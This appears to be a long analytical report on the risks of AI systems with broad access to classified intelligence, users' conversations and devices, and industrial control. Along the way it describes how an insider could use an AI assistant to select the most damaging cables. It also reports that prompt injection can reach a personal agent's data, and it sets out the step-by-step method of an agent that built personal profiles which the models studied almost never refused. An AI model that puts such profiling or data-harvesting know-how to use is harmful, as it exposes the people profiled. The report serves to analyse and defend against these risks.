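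Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, who had sponsored the 2004 legislation on sharing, were at the March 2011 hearing, and Serbu reported that they feared agencies would go back to hoarding information. In *Information Sharing in the Era of Wikileaks*, Collins (2011) blamed an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls" and warned against a "knee-jerk retreat". The evidence mostly supports her. The Commission had recommended wide searching together with rules on each piece of data and a record of each query. Net-Centric Diplomacy provided wide access without most of those safeguards. Investigators later used logs to reconstruct the downloads, but nobody was monitoring the logs at the time.

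Monitoring for mass downloads would probably have caught Manning. It would do less against a patient insider who took only a few well-chosen cables, and AI makes choosing them easy. A user with an assistant that could search the whole database could ask for the 20 cables that would most embarrass a particular ally and copy nothing else. But an assistant that returns answers instead of files, and limits how many questions each person can ask, would make it much harder to copy all 251,287 cables.

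### Filtering by clearance

AI has renewed the pressure to share. In October 2026 Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said the department's leaders expected every part of it to share and expose its data. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the office's work covers 800 data sources and about 3 million users.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company, Unstructured, prepares files for AI systems. Raymond says "compartmentalization goes out the window" if an analyst's AI assistant has access to everything. In his example, an analyst who works on Iraq should not read what secret agents report about Chinese military technology, but could ask such an assistant for the real names of all the agency's sources in an Asian country.

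Clearance-filtered retrieval is meant to prevent this by giving the model only what the person asking may see. German describes how such a system works, and Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* adds details about labels and logs. Together they suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software divides each report into passages. It labels every passage with its classification, compartments and source, and turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
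2. The Iraq analyst logs in, and the system looks up her clearance and compartments.
3. She asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf.
4. The system excludes every passage she may not read, then searches the rest for passages close in meaning to her question.
5. It sends those passages and the question to a commercial model on a secure server.
6. The model writes an answer from the passages, and the system shows her which reports it used.
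7. The system records who asked, which model ran, what it retrieved and which filters it applied.

If she asks for the names of agents in China, there will be nothing to find after step 4. The model can't supply the names from memory either, because it was never trained on them.

The system has to exclude documents above the analyst's clearance before the model reads anything. In his Federal News Network article, Ron Wilcom, a government contractor, imagines a system that retrieves a relevant document the analyst isn't cleared to read. She sees only a summary of it, but that is still a spill of classified data. A misdirected document would have its classification printed on it, whereas the summary looks like every other answer, so she may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

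Agencies can build a separate index for each classification level or put everything in one index and rely on labels to filter access. Wilcom prefers one index because separate ones duplicate data and lose context. But a single error in the filter could expose the whole index. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) allows for both designs. It makes one official responsible for directing technical ways to separate classification levels, "whether between systems or on the same system".

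Either way, the labels have to be right. If an index holds ten million passages and one in a thousand has too low a label, 10,000 passages are mislabelled. A mislabelled report in a filing cabinet might go unread for years, but search software will tend to retrieve it the first time someone asks a question it answers.

The filter also copies existing permissions. Manning's account could open the cables, so an assistant with a perfect clearance filter would have searched all of them. A clearance is a judgement about a person, whereas need to know depends on the task, and software cannot easily check what someone's task is. An agency could require users to name their project and limit retrieval to that project's files. But this relies on the assumption the Commission criticised, that someone can tell in advance which files a project will need.

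The bigger drawback is that connections between compartments are lost. If the report on al Hazmi had been in a compartment closed to the analyst, her assistant would have missed it just as she did. A system could tell her that a relevant report exists and whom to ask, which is close to what the Commission wanted. But sometimes the existence of a report is itself secret. If she asks whether the agency has a source in a certain foreign ministry and the system refers her to a closed file, she can infer that it probably does.

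The log in step 7 creates a smaller dilemma. German reports that these systems often delete questions and answers when a session ends so that no secrets remain, but Wilcom wants a thorough record of each query. An agency needs that record to catch another leaker like Manning, but anyone who read it could see in one place what every analyst was working on and what the agency didn't know.

### Training on secrets

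The other design puts the secrets into the model's internal parameters, called weights. During training, each document slightly changes a large number of weights, and documents on different subjects change many of the same ones. No separate part of the model holds the reports on China, so the software has nothing to switch off when the Iraq analyst logs in.

Models memorise only some of their training data, so German goes too far in warning that the right prompt could reveal the contents of any file in it. But an agency can't tell in advance which secrets a prompt could extract, so it would be reckless to protect an agent's name by hoping that the model hadn't memorised it.

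An agency that wanted to keep need to know with such a model could admit only people cleared for everything in the training data. If the data came from every compartment, hardly anyone would qualify. Or it could train several models on different data. With ten compartments there are

$$2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$$

possible combinations of access, each of which would need its own model. Most combinations would have no users, but a person who gained or lost access to one compartment might still need a different model. With retrieval, an administrator changes one entry in a table.

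Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the dilemma to German as a "Catch-22". "Feed it enough, it knows too much," she says, and a model that gets too little can't do its job. She is right about work that depends on connecting secrets, but a good deal of staff work doesn't. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers had used its unclassified platform to produce a complete order for an exercise in six weeks. The job usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

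In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for the riskier design, which would let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would train in an accredited data centre, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department would first test how well models did with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

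The models already on classified networks could read secret documents when answering questions but didn't learn from them. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that training could make their answers more accurate, for example about a situation that resembles a past event the public never heard of. Training can also teach skills that retrieval can't easily supply, such as recognising a missile launcher under camouflage after learning from thousands of classified images. Training on such images would put fewer people at risk than training on reports from human sources.

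Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thought the main danger was inside the department. The military would have separate versions of the models, so the secrets wouldn't reach the public through an ordinary chatbot. But if the whole department used the same model, staff could get information above their clearance. The weights would also be a new kind of aggregated store, and anyone who stole a copy would have traces of everything the model had learned.

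By early December 2026, seven months after the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies, no one had publicly confirmed that such training had begun. In September, Vincent described the models in use as "military-tuned" but gave no details of the data used to tune them. OpenAI has promised not to train its public or commercial models on data from the unclassified platform, but that promise doesn't cover a separate government version. Military Times reported in August that the department was still developing and testing AI for classified combat operations.

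Keeping secrets out of a model's weights also makes it easier to change suppliers, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. If Claude had been trained on the department's secrets, each replacement would have needed the same training, and someone would have had to secure or destroy every copy of the old model.

### How to classify an answer

Even with a perfect filter, an assistant can produce an answer more secret than anything it read. Suppose the CIA has a source in a foreign defence ministry. A Secret report gives the source's account of a closed meeting on 4 March and mentions that the source met a CIA officer in the capital on 6 March. A second Secret report, from the embassy, lists the four people at the closed meeting and notes that three of them flew abroad on 5 March and came back a week later. An analyst with a Secret clearance asks the assistant who in the ministry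 might be talking to foreigners, and the assistant names the fourth person, the only one of the four who could have met the officer on 6 March.

The analyst was allowed to read both reports, so the filter worked. But the source's name could get the source killed, and an agency would normally classify it at a higher level and restrict it to a compartment. Section 1.7(e) of the executive order on classified information covers collections of unclassified items, and the same reasoning applies to classified items that together warrant a higher classification.

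People who write from classified reports normally give the new document the highest marking among its sources. Under that rule, the agency would mark this answer Secret, which is too low. It could instead mark every answer at the highest level the system handles, but then the Iraq analyst might be unable to read the answer to her own question, and nobody could send an ally a routine count of warships.

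A checking program would do better, but most of its flags would be false because the answers it looks for are rare. Suppose 5 answers in every 1,000 deserve a higher marking, and the checker catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For every 1,000 answers, it would flag about 55, only about 5 of them correctly. It would also miss about one answer that deserved a higher marking for every 4,000 it checked. Reviewers who find that nine flags in ten are false may stop reading them carefully.

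People can't realistically check every answer either. Hundreds of Defense Department officials have the authority to make original classification decisions, according to a notice described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If there were 500 of them and staff asked a million questions a day, each official would have about 14 seconds per answer in an eight-hour day.

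A post from Canisius University notes that officials could check older inference programs in advance because they used a limited set of human-written rules. Officials can't check a language model this way because it has no such set of rules.

The post also considers letting a Top Secret model check the answers of a Secret one. If the checker replies that an answer contains Top Secret information, the Secret system now holds that information, and technicians have to take it offline and clean it. An agency could avoid this by producing answers on the Top Secret side and sending only those that pass the check to the Secret side, but analysts could still learn something from a missing answer. If the assistant will discuss three of the officials at a meeting but not the fourth, the analyst can guess that the answer about the fourth contained Top Secret information.

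Combined answers can also be wrong, and a high classification marking makes mistakes harder to find. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* recounts that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system combined intercepts with public data and led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. If only a handful of people can read such an answer, a shipping expert who could correct it may never see it.

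Official guidance offers little help with any of this. *ISOO Notice 2026-01*, dated 30 March 2026, comes from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification. It confirms that existing orders and regulations on classified information apply to AI. Staff may not enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for classified information. A similar ban covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. The notice also advises agencies to update their policies and to bring their security, classification and technology staff together before allowing such data on an AI system.

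These rules mostly cover what people enter into AI systems. The notice contains no rule for compilation by AI and no instructions for marking an AI system's output. Section 1.7(e) therefore still applies, and it requires an official to judge each compilation.

The notice's definition of a "closed" AI system may give false comfort. It covers systems whose behaviour stays fixed after deployment and whose output people can largely know in advance, and its examples include pre-trained models that receive no updates. A language model with frozen weights matches that example, but people can't largely know its output in advance, because even without learning anything new it can combine two reports in a way that nobody foresaw.

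### ACME and the case against over-classification

The Pentagon is responding by using more AI. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. ExecutiveGov reports that a limited version must be running within 180 days, by early April 2027. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions.

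That phrase could describe a searchable library of people's decisions or a system that makes the decisions itself. Under the executive order, an official with the proper authority has to decide, so ACME could formally only advise. In practice, an official with thousands of items to approve may accept whatever ACME recommends. The Pentagon didn't immediately answer Lawrence's questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

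The main argument for the pilot is that over-classification is a problem. Feinberg's memo says outdated procedures cause incorrect markings, which keep systems from working together, and slow releases, which erode public trust. An Air Force notice from August describes a manual process with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the Air Force says the manual system can't share data fast enough, and it wants the tool partly to support a plan for connecting military operations on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere.

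The 9/11 Commission had made much the same complaint 22 years earlier, finding that security rules encouraged over-classification and that nobody had to bear the long-term consequences. The backlog of 140 million pages shows how large those consequences have become. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 2,300 working years to get through it. Better classification labels would also make clearance-filtered retrieval safer, since the filter relies on them.

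Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that the memo was right to worry about over-classification, which can keep information from allies who need it during a joint operation. He expects most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But AI could make mistakes faster than people do, and an adversary might then get wrongly released information from a partner with weaker security.

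Wallin also raised an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary pieces together a secret from separately declassified items. This is the old mosaic theory, and automation makes the risk more pressing. A reviewer who judges pages one at a time would be right to release each of the documents that together revealed the deployment to Norway. Human reviewers also miss what documents reveal in combination, but they release them slowly. If ACME cleared the backlog in a few years, an adversary with its own AI could search the whole collection at once.

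ACME might also catch what human reviewers miss. Before releasing a page, it could search for everything already public on the same subject and test whether the page and that material together would reveal a secret. It would have to know the secret to recognise it, so a version of ACME that could do this well would need access to the secrets, the released documents and the reasons for each classification decision. Anyone who broke into it would have a guide to what the Pentagon most wants to hide.

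## AI over all user activity

Nearly everyone writes messages and searches that they wouldn't want an employer, a relative or a court to read together. An AI system can have access to this activity in three ways. A personal agent reads one person's mail, screen and accounts. An employer's system monitors all of an organisation's staff. A provider such as OpenAI or Google holds the conversations of hundreds of millions of users. Whoever runs the system has legitimate access in all three cases, so a lot of harm can occur without anyone stealing data.

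### What each position offers, and to whom

A personal agent with broad access can handle a task that spans several of a user's accounts. If an airline cancels a woman's flight, her agent can find the booking in her mail, see from her calendar that she has to be in Oslo by nine, warn her host and charge a new ticket to the right card. If the agent lacked access to any one of those sources, she would have to do part of the job herself. But a controlling partner who knows her passcode could ask the same agent where she went last Thursday and whom she has told about it. Without the agent, he would have to spend an evening searching her phone, and he would need to know what to look for. A stranger could also reach her data through prompt injection.

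This access is hard to control from inside the agent. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the maker of a simple chatbot can enforce privacy in one place, by filtering the final answer. An agent also writes search queries, passes text to other programs and keeps notes, and a note from one session can appear in another.

Employers mostly want to detect intruders. A security team that sees only logins may not notice a stolen password. If it can also see that the account opened 4,000 customer files at 3 a.m. and that its owner's calendar had her on leave, it can be fairly sure the password was stolen. But a record detailed enough to show this will also show when the owner is ill, talking to a union or, as in TOP-Bench's expense report example, looking for another job.

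The clothing company H&M misused such information without AI. At its service centre in Nuremberg, team leaders kept notes on what employees told them after holidays and sick leave, including diagnoses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of these notes, and the company used them in decisions about people's jobs. Employees found out in October 2019, when a configuration error let everyone in the company read the files for several hours. Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million a year later. An AI system that listened to every meeting could keep notes like these on everyone without team leaders having to write them.

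By compiling activity across conversations, a provider can detect misuse that no single conversation reveals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small technical tasks that each looked harmless, but a provider can compare requests and see that together they form an attack.

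The provider's managers, its contractors, a future owner or a court could use the same logs for other purposes, and a court has already done so.

### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. The Times wanted to see what ChatGPT had told users, to show that ChatGPT reproduced those articles or competed with them. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025.

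That month Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who built on OpenAI's models. It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses with contracts under which OpenAI stores nothing. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI said it would keep some of the data dating from April to September because the Times was still demanding it.

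The next dispute was about handing over the logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) adds that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers.

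The judges reasoned that even chats without any newspaper text were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers replace the originals in the market. Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought they were protected well enough, because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order governed the use of the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people recorded by a wiretap, since the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

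The first safeguard does less for heavy users than the numbers suggest. Suppose the sample came from 40 billion conversations, of which one person had written 1,000. The expected number of that person's chats in the sample is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{20\text{ million}}{40\text{ billion}} = 0.5,$$

so the chance that it contains at least one is about $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%.

Removing names leaves quasi-identifiers, such as a rare illness or a small town, but there may be little left to read if OpenAI masks those too. OpenAI says it complied with the order. It says it used a process meant to remove or mask private information, and controls to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material. In July the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), complained that OpenAI had redacted the logs until they were "unusable". They also alleged that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations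 and replaced millions of the logs they had requested. They want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it was defending users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August it asked the court to reject the sanctions, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

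Meanwhile, more people gained a right to see more logs. A court filing by OpenAI (2025) shows that Wang also ordered it to give the 20 million chats to a second group of plaintiffs, who are suing as a class. In March 2026 she added 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently discovered these logs. On 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether either side could win without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

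The publishers may well need this evidence, and many companies would be impossible to sue if courts let them withhold records whenever they mentioned customers' privacy. But ChatGPT's users had no part in the dispute and couldn't have foreseen it when they typed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, who replied to OpenAI that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. That is a little unfair, because many users want their old chats kept. Still, the case of customers with zero-retention contracts supports his point, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve and the preservation order didn't affect them.

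In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a different remedy, an "AI privilege" like the one that protects conversations with a lawyer or doctor (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). American courts have not recognized such a privilege so far. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes *United States v. Heppner*, in which a judge ruled in February 2026 that documents a defendant had made with a public AI tool were not privileged, partly because the tool's privacy policy let the provider collect and use what people typed. Terms that give a provider broad rights to user data can therefore also weaken users' legal protection against third parties.

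### Data that changes purpose

The Times case is unusual because the new use of the data was public and two judges reviewed it. More often, a company changes its terms. Anthropic used to train models on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed. Mireshghallah and Li report that it then gave users until September 28, 2025, to opt out, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who didn't. Under the same rules, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down let Anthropic keep that conversation for up to ten years, even if the user had opted out of training, which few people would expect.

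Data can also pass to another company. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) describes a proposed class action in which two users say that outside firms review ChatGPT conversations without consent. *OpenAI Accused Of Giving ChatGPT User Info To Meta, Google* (Konnath, May 2026) covers another, which alleges that user information went to Meta and Google. Neither allegation is proven. In one privacy suit, OpenAI argues that the plaintiff had agreed to terms that "expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties (*OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, MediaPost, 2026). If the argument succeeds, the suit will have been decided by a sentence that hardly anyone reads.

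Some companies keep conversations for quality checks but fail to secure them. In early 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases from Sears Home Services, an American repair business, that anyone could open without a password. Wharton reports that they held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI assistants, with names, addresses and phone numbers. Some recordings ran for hours and picked up household noise after the call ended, which Sears probably did not intend. The exposure ended shortly after Fowler reported it.

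Purpose limitation in European data protection law is meant to stop this drift. Under it, an organisation should use data only for the purpose it stated when collecting it. Lahjouji and Colaco trace a technical version to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the person's consent to each item and check both on every request. This works reasonably well for a column of phone numbers, but it is harder to attach one purpose to a conversation in which someone asks about a broken boiler and mentions an illness, a neighbour and an overdraft.

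Language models also make it much cheaper to use stored data for a new purpose. A shop that wanted to know which of its customers were in debt once had to ask them, buy the information or pay analysts to build a statistical model. A company with years of chat logs can now use a language model to search them for the answer. The same data can now serve purposes that nobody had in mind when users agreed to the terms.

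### Why a compiled life is more private than its parts

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the law professor Daniel Solove gave an influential account of why compiling facts about a person can be harmful even if someone already knew each fact. He calls this harm aggregation, meaning that facts are joined together, whether or not anyone stores them in one place. People tell different things to their doctor, bank and friends, and expect each of them to know only a part. Whoever joins the parts learns more than the person chose to tell anyone, and gains power over that person. The combined facts may also mislead because they have lost their context, yet an employer or official may act on them. Solove lists secondary use, which means using information for an unrelated new purpose without consent, as a separate harm.

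People can lose privacy when someone compiles facts about them that were already public. The Supreme Court recognized this in 1989 in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, after journalists requested the FBI's record of one man's arrests and convictions. Much of the information in such a record is public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the court let the FBI withhold the compiled version. The separate entries had what the court called "practical obscurity" because finding them one at a time took so much work.

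*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) used related reasoning to limit police searches. While investigating robberies around Detroit, the FBI obtained phone company records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, which gave 12,898 locations over 127 days, or about 100 a day. The agents had a court order but no warrant, which would have required stronger evidence. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank.

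The court ruled 5–4 for Carpenter. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a long record of someone's movements reveals their family, political, religious and sexual associations. He also doubted that people really share their location voluntarily, since a phone creates the record automatically and modern life is hard without a phone. Because phone companies store these records for years, the police could look back at anyone's movements without having suspected them at the time.

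The dissenters questioned where the majority had drawn the line. Justice Anthony Kennedy saw no principled difference between location records and bank records, which may reveal just as much and which police can still get without a warrant. The majority had held that police need a warrant to get seven days of location records, but declined to say whether they need one for fewer. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked why the majority chose seven days and not ten, three or one, especially since the FBI had asked a company for seven days of records and the company had produced only two.

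The majority had no good answer to Gorsuch, although courts can work with a rough number, as drivers do with speed limits. The right number also depends on the harm the limit is meant to prevent. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points of time and place could single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users, so a seven-day limit would be far too long to prevent identification. But the majority was worried about a detailed picture of someone's life, which probably takes days or weeks to form.

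Conversations with an AI only partly fit this reasoning. They can reveal more than cell tower records do, including what someone is afraid of, but people type them deliberately, and Judge Stein relied on that in the Times case. An assistant that records the screen automatically would be closer to Carpenter's phone, because the user doesn't deliberately submit what it collects.

### Profiles for under $3

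Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how little practical obscurity is left. They built an agent called IcebergExplorer that starts with a person's name and employer or university and works in a loop:

1. It writes search queries and scores the results for relevance, novelty and likely value.
2. It opens the promising pages and extracts text, images and links.
3. It checks that each page is about the right person, then adds, corrects or deletes facts in a profile.
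4. It draws conclusions that no single page contains, looks for gaps and starts again.

The first test used 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The researchers checked every fact by hand and gave the same task to human experts.

| Investigator | Facts per person | Accuracy | Minutes per person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 |
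| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 |

The figures in the paper's summary (over 90% accuracy, within 10 minutes, for under $3) combine results from different models. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was faster but refused to profile 30% of the people. Even so, at $3 each, profiling a company's 5,000 employees would cost $15,000, while the human experts would need about 1,500 hours.

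Accuracy here means the share of reported facts that were true, so it doesn't measure what the agent missed. At 93% accuracy, Gemini's profiles also contain about seven false statements each, and an employer who bought one wouldn't know which statements were false. These errors are a countable example of the misleading portraits that worried Solove.

Half of the study's main participants were scholars, who are easy targets because universities and journals publish so much about them, and the researchers regard the leakage they found as a possible upper bound. In a second test, the agent with GPT-4.1 took six minutes to find 68 facts about each of 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked their own profiles and found them 92% accurate.

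The deepest inferences were the most unpleasant. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city and, at weekends, from another city, and had reviewed expensive restaurants in both. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and an approximate income, all of which the volunteer confirmed.

Most of the defences the researchers tried failed. They told the models to refuse privacy-invading tasks, but the models almost never did, probably because each step looked like ordinary text processing. Hidden instructions on the target's own web page, meant to confuse the agent, worked at most 0.23% of the time. Some volunteers had more success using their profiles to send specific deletion requests to the original publishers, who removed the material.

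### Agents that cross between applications

Unlike IcebergExplorer, which had only public pages to work with, a personal agent starts with access to the user's mailbox. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues that this removes a protection people rarely notice, which is that a phone's operating system keeps applications apart so that a game can't read a banking app's files. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, adds the date to a calendar and messages friends. It would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and Signal, which is close to full control of the device. She said such agents threaten to break the "blood-brain barrier" between applications and the operating system.

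Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. An agent that reads the screen sees them after decryption, so a single participant who runs one exposes the whole chat's messages to it, and the other members have no way of knowing. If one person in ten runs such an agent, the chance that a group chat of 20 people includes at least one of them is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

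Companies that build these systems reply, first, that much of the processing can stay on the device. Microsoft's Recall, which takes frequent screenshots of a PC for the user to search later, stores them on that PC. Apple runs smaller AI tasks on the phone and sends harder ones to servers it designed to keep nothing afterwards. These designs are a good answer to the problem in the Times case, since a provider can't hand over logs it never had, but they don't protect a user from a partner who knows the passcode. Whittaker also doubts that a model powerful enough for her concert example could run on a phone, so the data would probably go to a server anyway.

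Recall also shows that data stored locally still needs protection. In 2024 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that an early version kept the text from users' screens in an unencrypted database, which any malicious program running on the PC could copy. Microsoft delayed the launch, encrypted the data and made the feature optional. Signal still didn't trust it. Microsoft had given app developers no proper way to opt out, so in 2025 Signal began marking its Windows app as copyright-protected video, which makes Recall's screenshots of it come out blank.

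The other reply is that permission prompts keep the user in charge. They do help prevent expensive mistakes, as when OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks before it makes a purchase. But someone who grants an agent access to their calendar, and later to their messages, is never asked whether it may connect the two. A user who sees 40 prompts a day will also stop reading them. And the vendor can change the default. Mireshghallah and Li note that a July 2025 update gave Google's Gemini access to Phone, Messages and WhatsApp on Android phones even if the user had switched off its activity setting.

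### Studying users in groups

Providers need to know how people use and misuse their models, so they have a reason to look at conversations even if they never train on them. Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn this without having staff read individual chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the summaries for anything identifying. Analysts see only what is left, arranged from broad themes to narrow ones.

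In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It has also grouped together conversations from a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked alarming, but the group revealed the misuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

To remove them, however, someone had to trace a group back to particular accounts. Clio limits what analysts see, but the provider still holds the original conversations, and a court or an intruder can obtain those directly. Clio also relies on minimum group sizes and on a model to leave out private details, which don't provide the mathematical guarantee that differential privacy does. Anthropic tested the summaries for private details and found few, but users have to trust its account of how staff use the system now.

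The minimum group size also makes Clio less useful for safety. If Clio required 1,000 accounts in a group, its results would omit a fraud ring of 12 people, or one person planning an attack alone, unless their chats resembled many others. To find the lone attacker, a provider has to scan conversations one by one, which requires access that Clio's analysts don't need.

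## AI over all industrial control functions

Most of the harm in industry comes from what machines do, whereas with classified reports and user activity it comes from what someone learns. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. An intruder who copies a boiler's drawings has stolen information, but a wrong command to the boiler can injure anyone standing next to it.

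A wrong command also takes effect immediately. Running a pump dry can destroy it in minutes, whereas an organisation that discovers a theft of files may have weeks before anyone uses them. Large equipment is slow to replace, and a new high-voltage transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

Plants have some defences that don't depend on the main control software. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, whatever the controller commands. Many plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts equipment down when it leaves its safe range. In 2017 intruders reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and were discovered when a fault in their software triggered a shutdown. An AI that operated every function in a plant, including the safety system, would remove the independence that makes that system useful.

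### Many failures in the same minute

Power grids keep spare capacity so that they can survive the loss of a few generators. Suppose a region has ten power stations of 300 megawatts (MW) each and 600 MW in reserve, so it can lose any two stations without a blackout. Each station has its own control system, which has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more stations fail on the same day is

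$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{10-k} \approx 0.011\%,$$

which means a blackout about once in 24 years.

If one control system runs all ten stations and also has a 1% chance of failing each day, the region loses the same number of stations on average, but it has a blackout about every 100 days. The single system would have to fail almost 90 times less often to cause as few blackouts as ten separate systems. Reserves work because stations usually fail at different times, and a single control system can make them all fail at once.

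### The layers of a plant

Engineers describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the machinery up to head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) uses the model to describe where AI is now deployed. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with two other US security agencies and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

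| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for one process or line | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory software for one process | Models that look for early signs of faulty equipment |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored plant data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
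| 4–5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents that analyse plant and office data |

In a waterworks, a sensor measures how much water is in a tank (level 0) and a controller starts a pump when the tank runs low (level 1). An operator watches several tanks on a screen and can change the point at which each pump starts (level 2). Site engineers use months of readings to plan repairs (level 3), and head office pays the electricity bill (level 4). Well-designed plants have a guarded zone between levels 3 and 4, so that someone who breaks into head office's computers can't start a pump.

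According to the agencies, plants typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The division is less strict in practice; at Ruwais, for example, Honeywell's agents act for the operator in the control room. An AI that operated all of a plant's functions would need a connection through every level, including the guarded zone if the AI ran in an outside data centre.

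### What companies have gained so far

Direct AI control can save a lot of energy. In 2018 Google reported average energy savings of about 30% after it let AI control the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. The local control system checked these against its own limits before applying them, and staff could take over at any time. In Japan, ENEOS Materials let an AI from the engineering company Yokogawa run a distillation process for 35 days in 2022, and the companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

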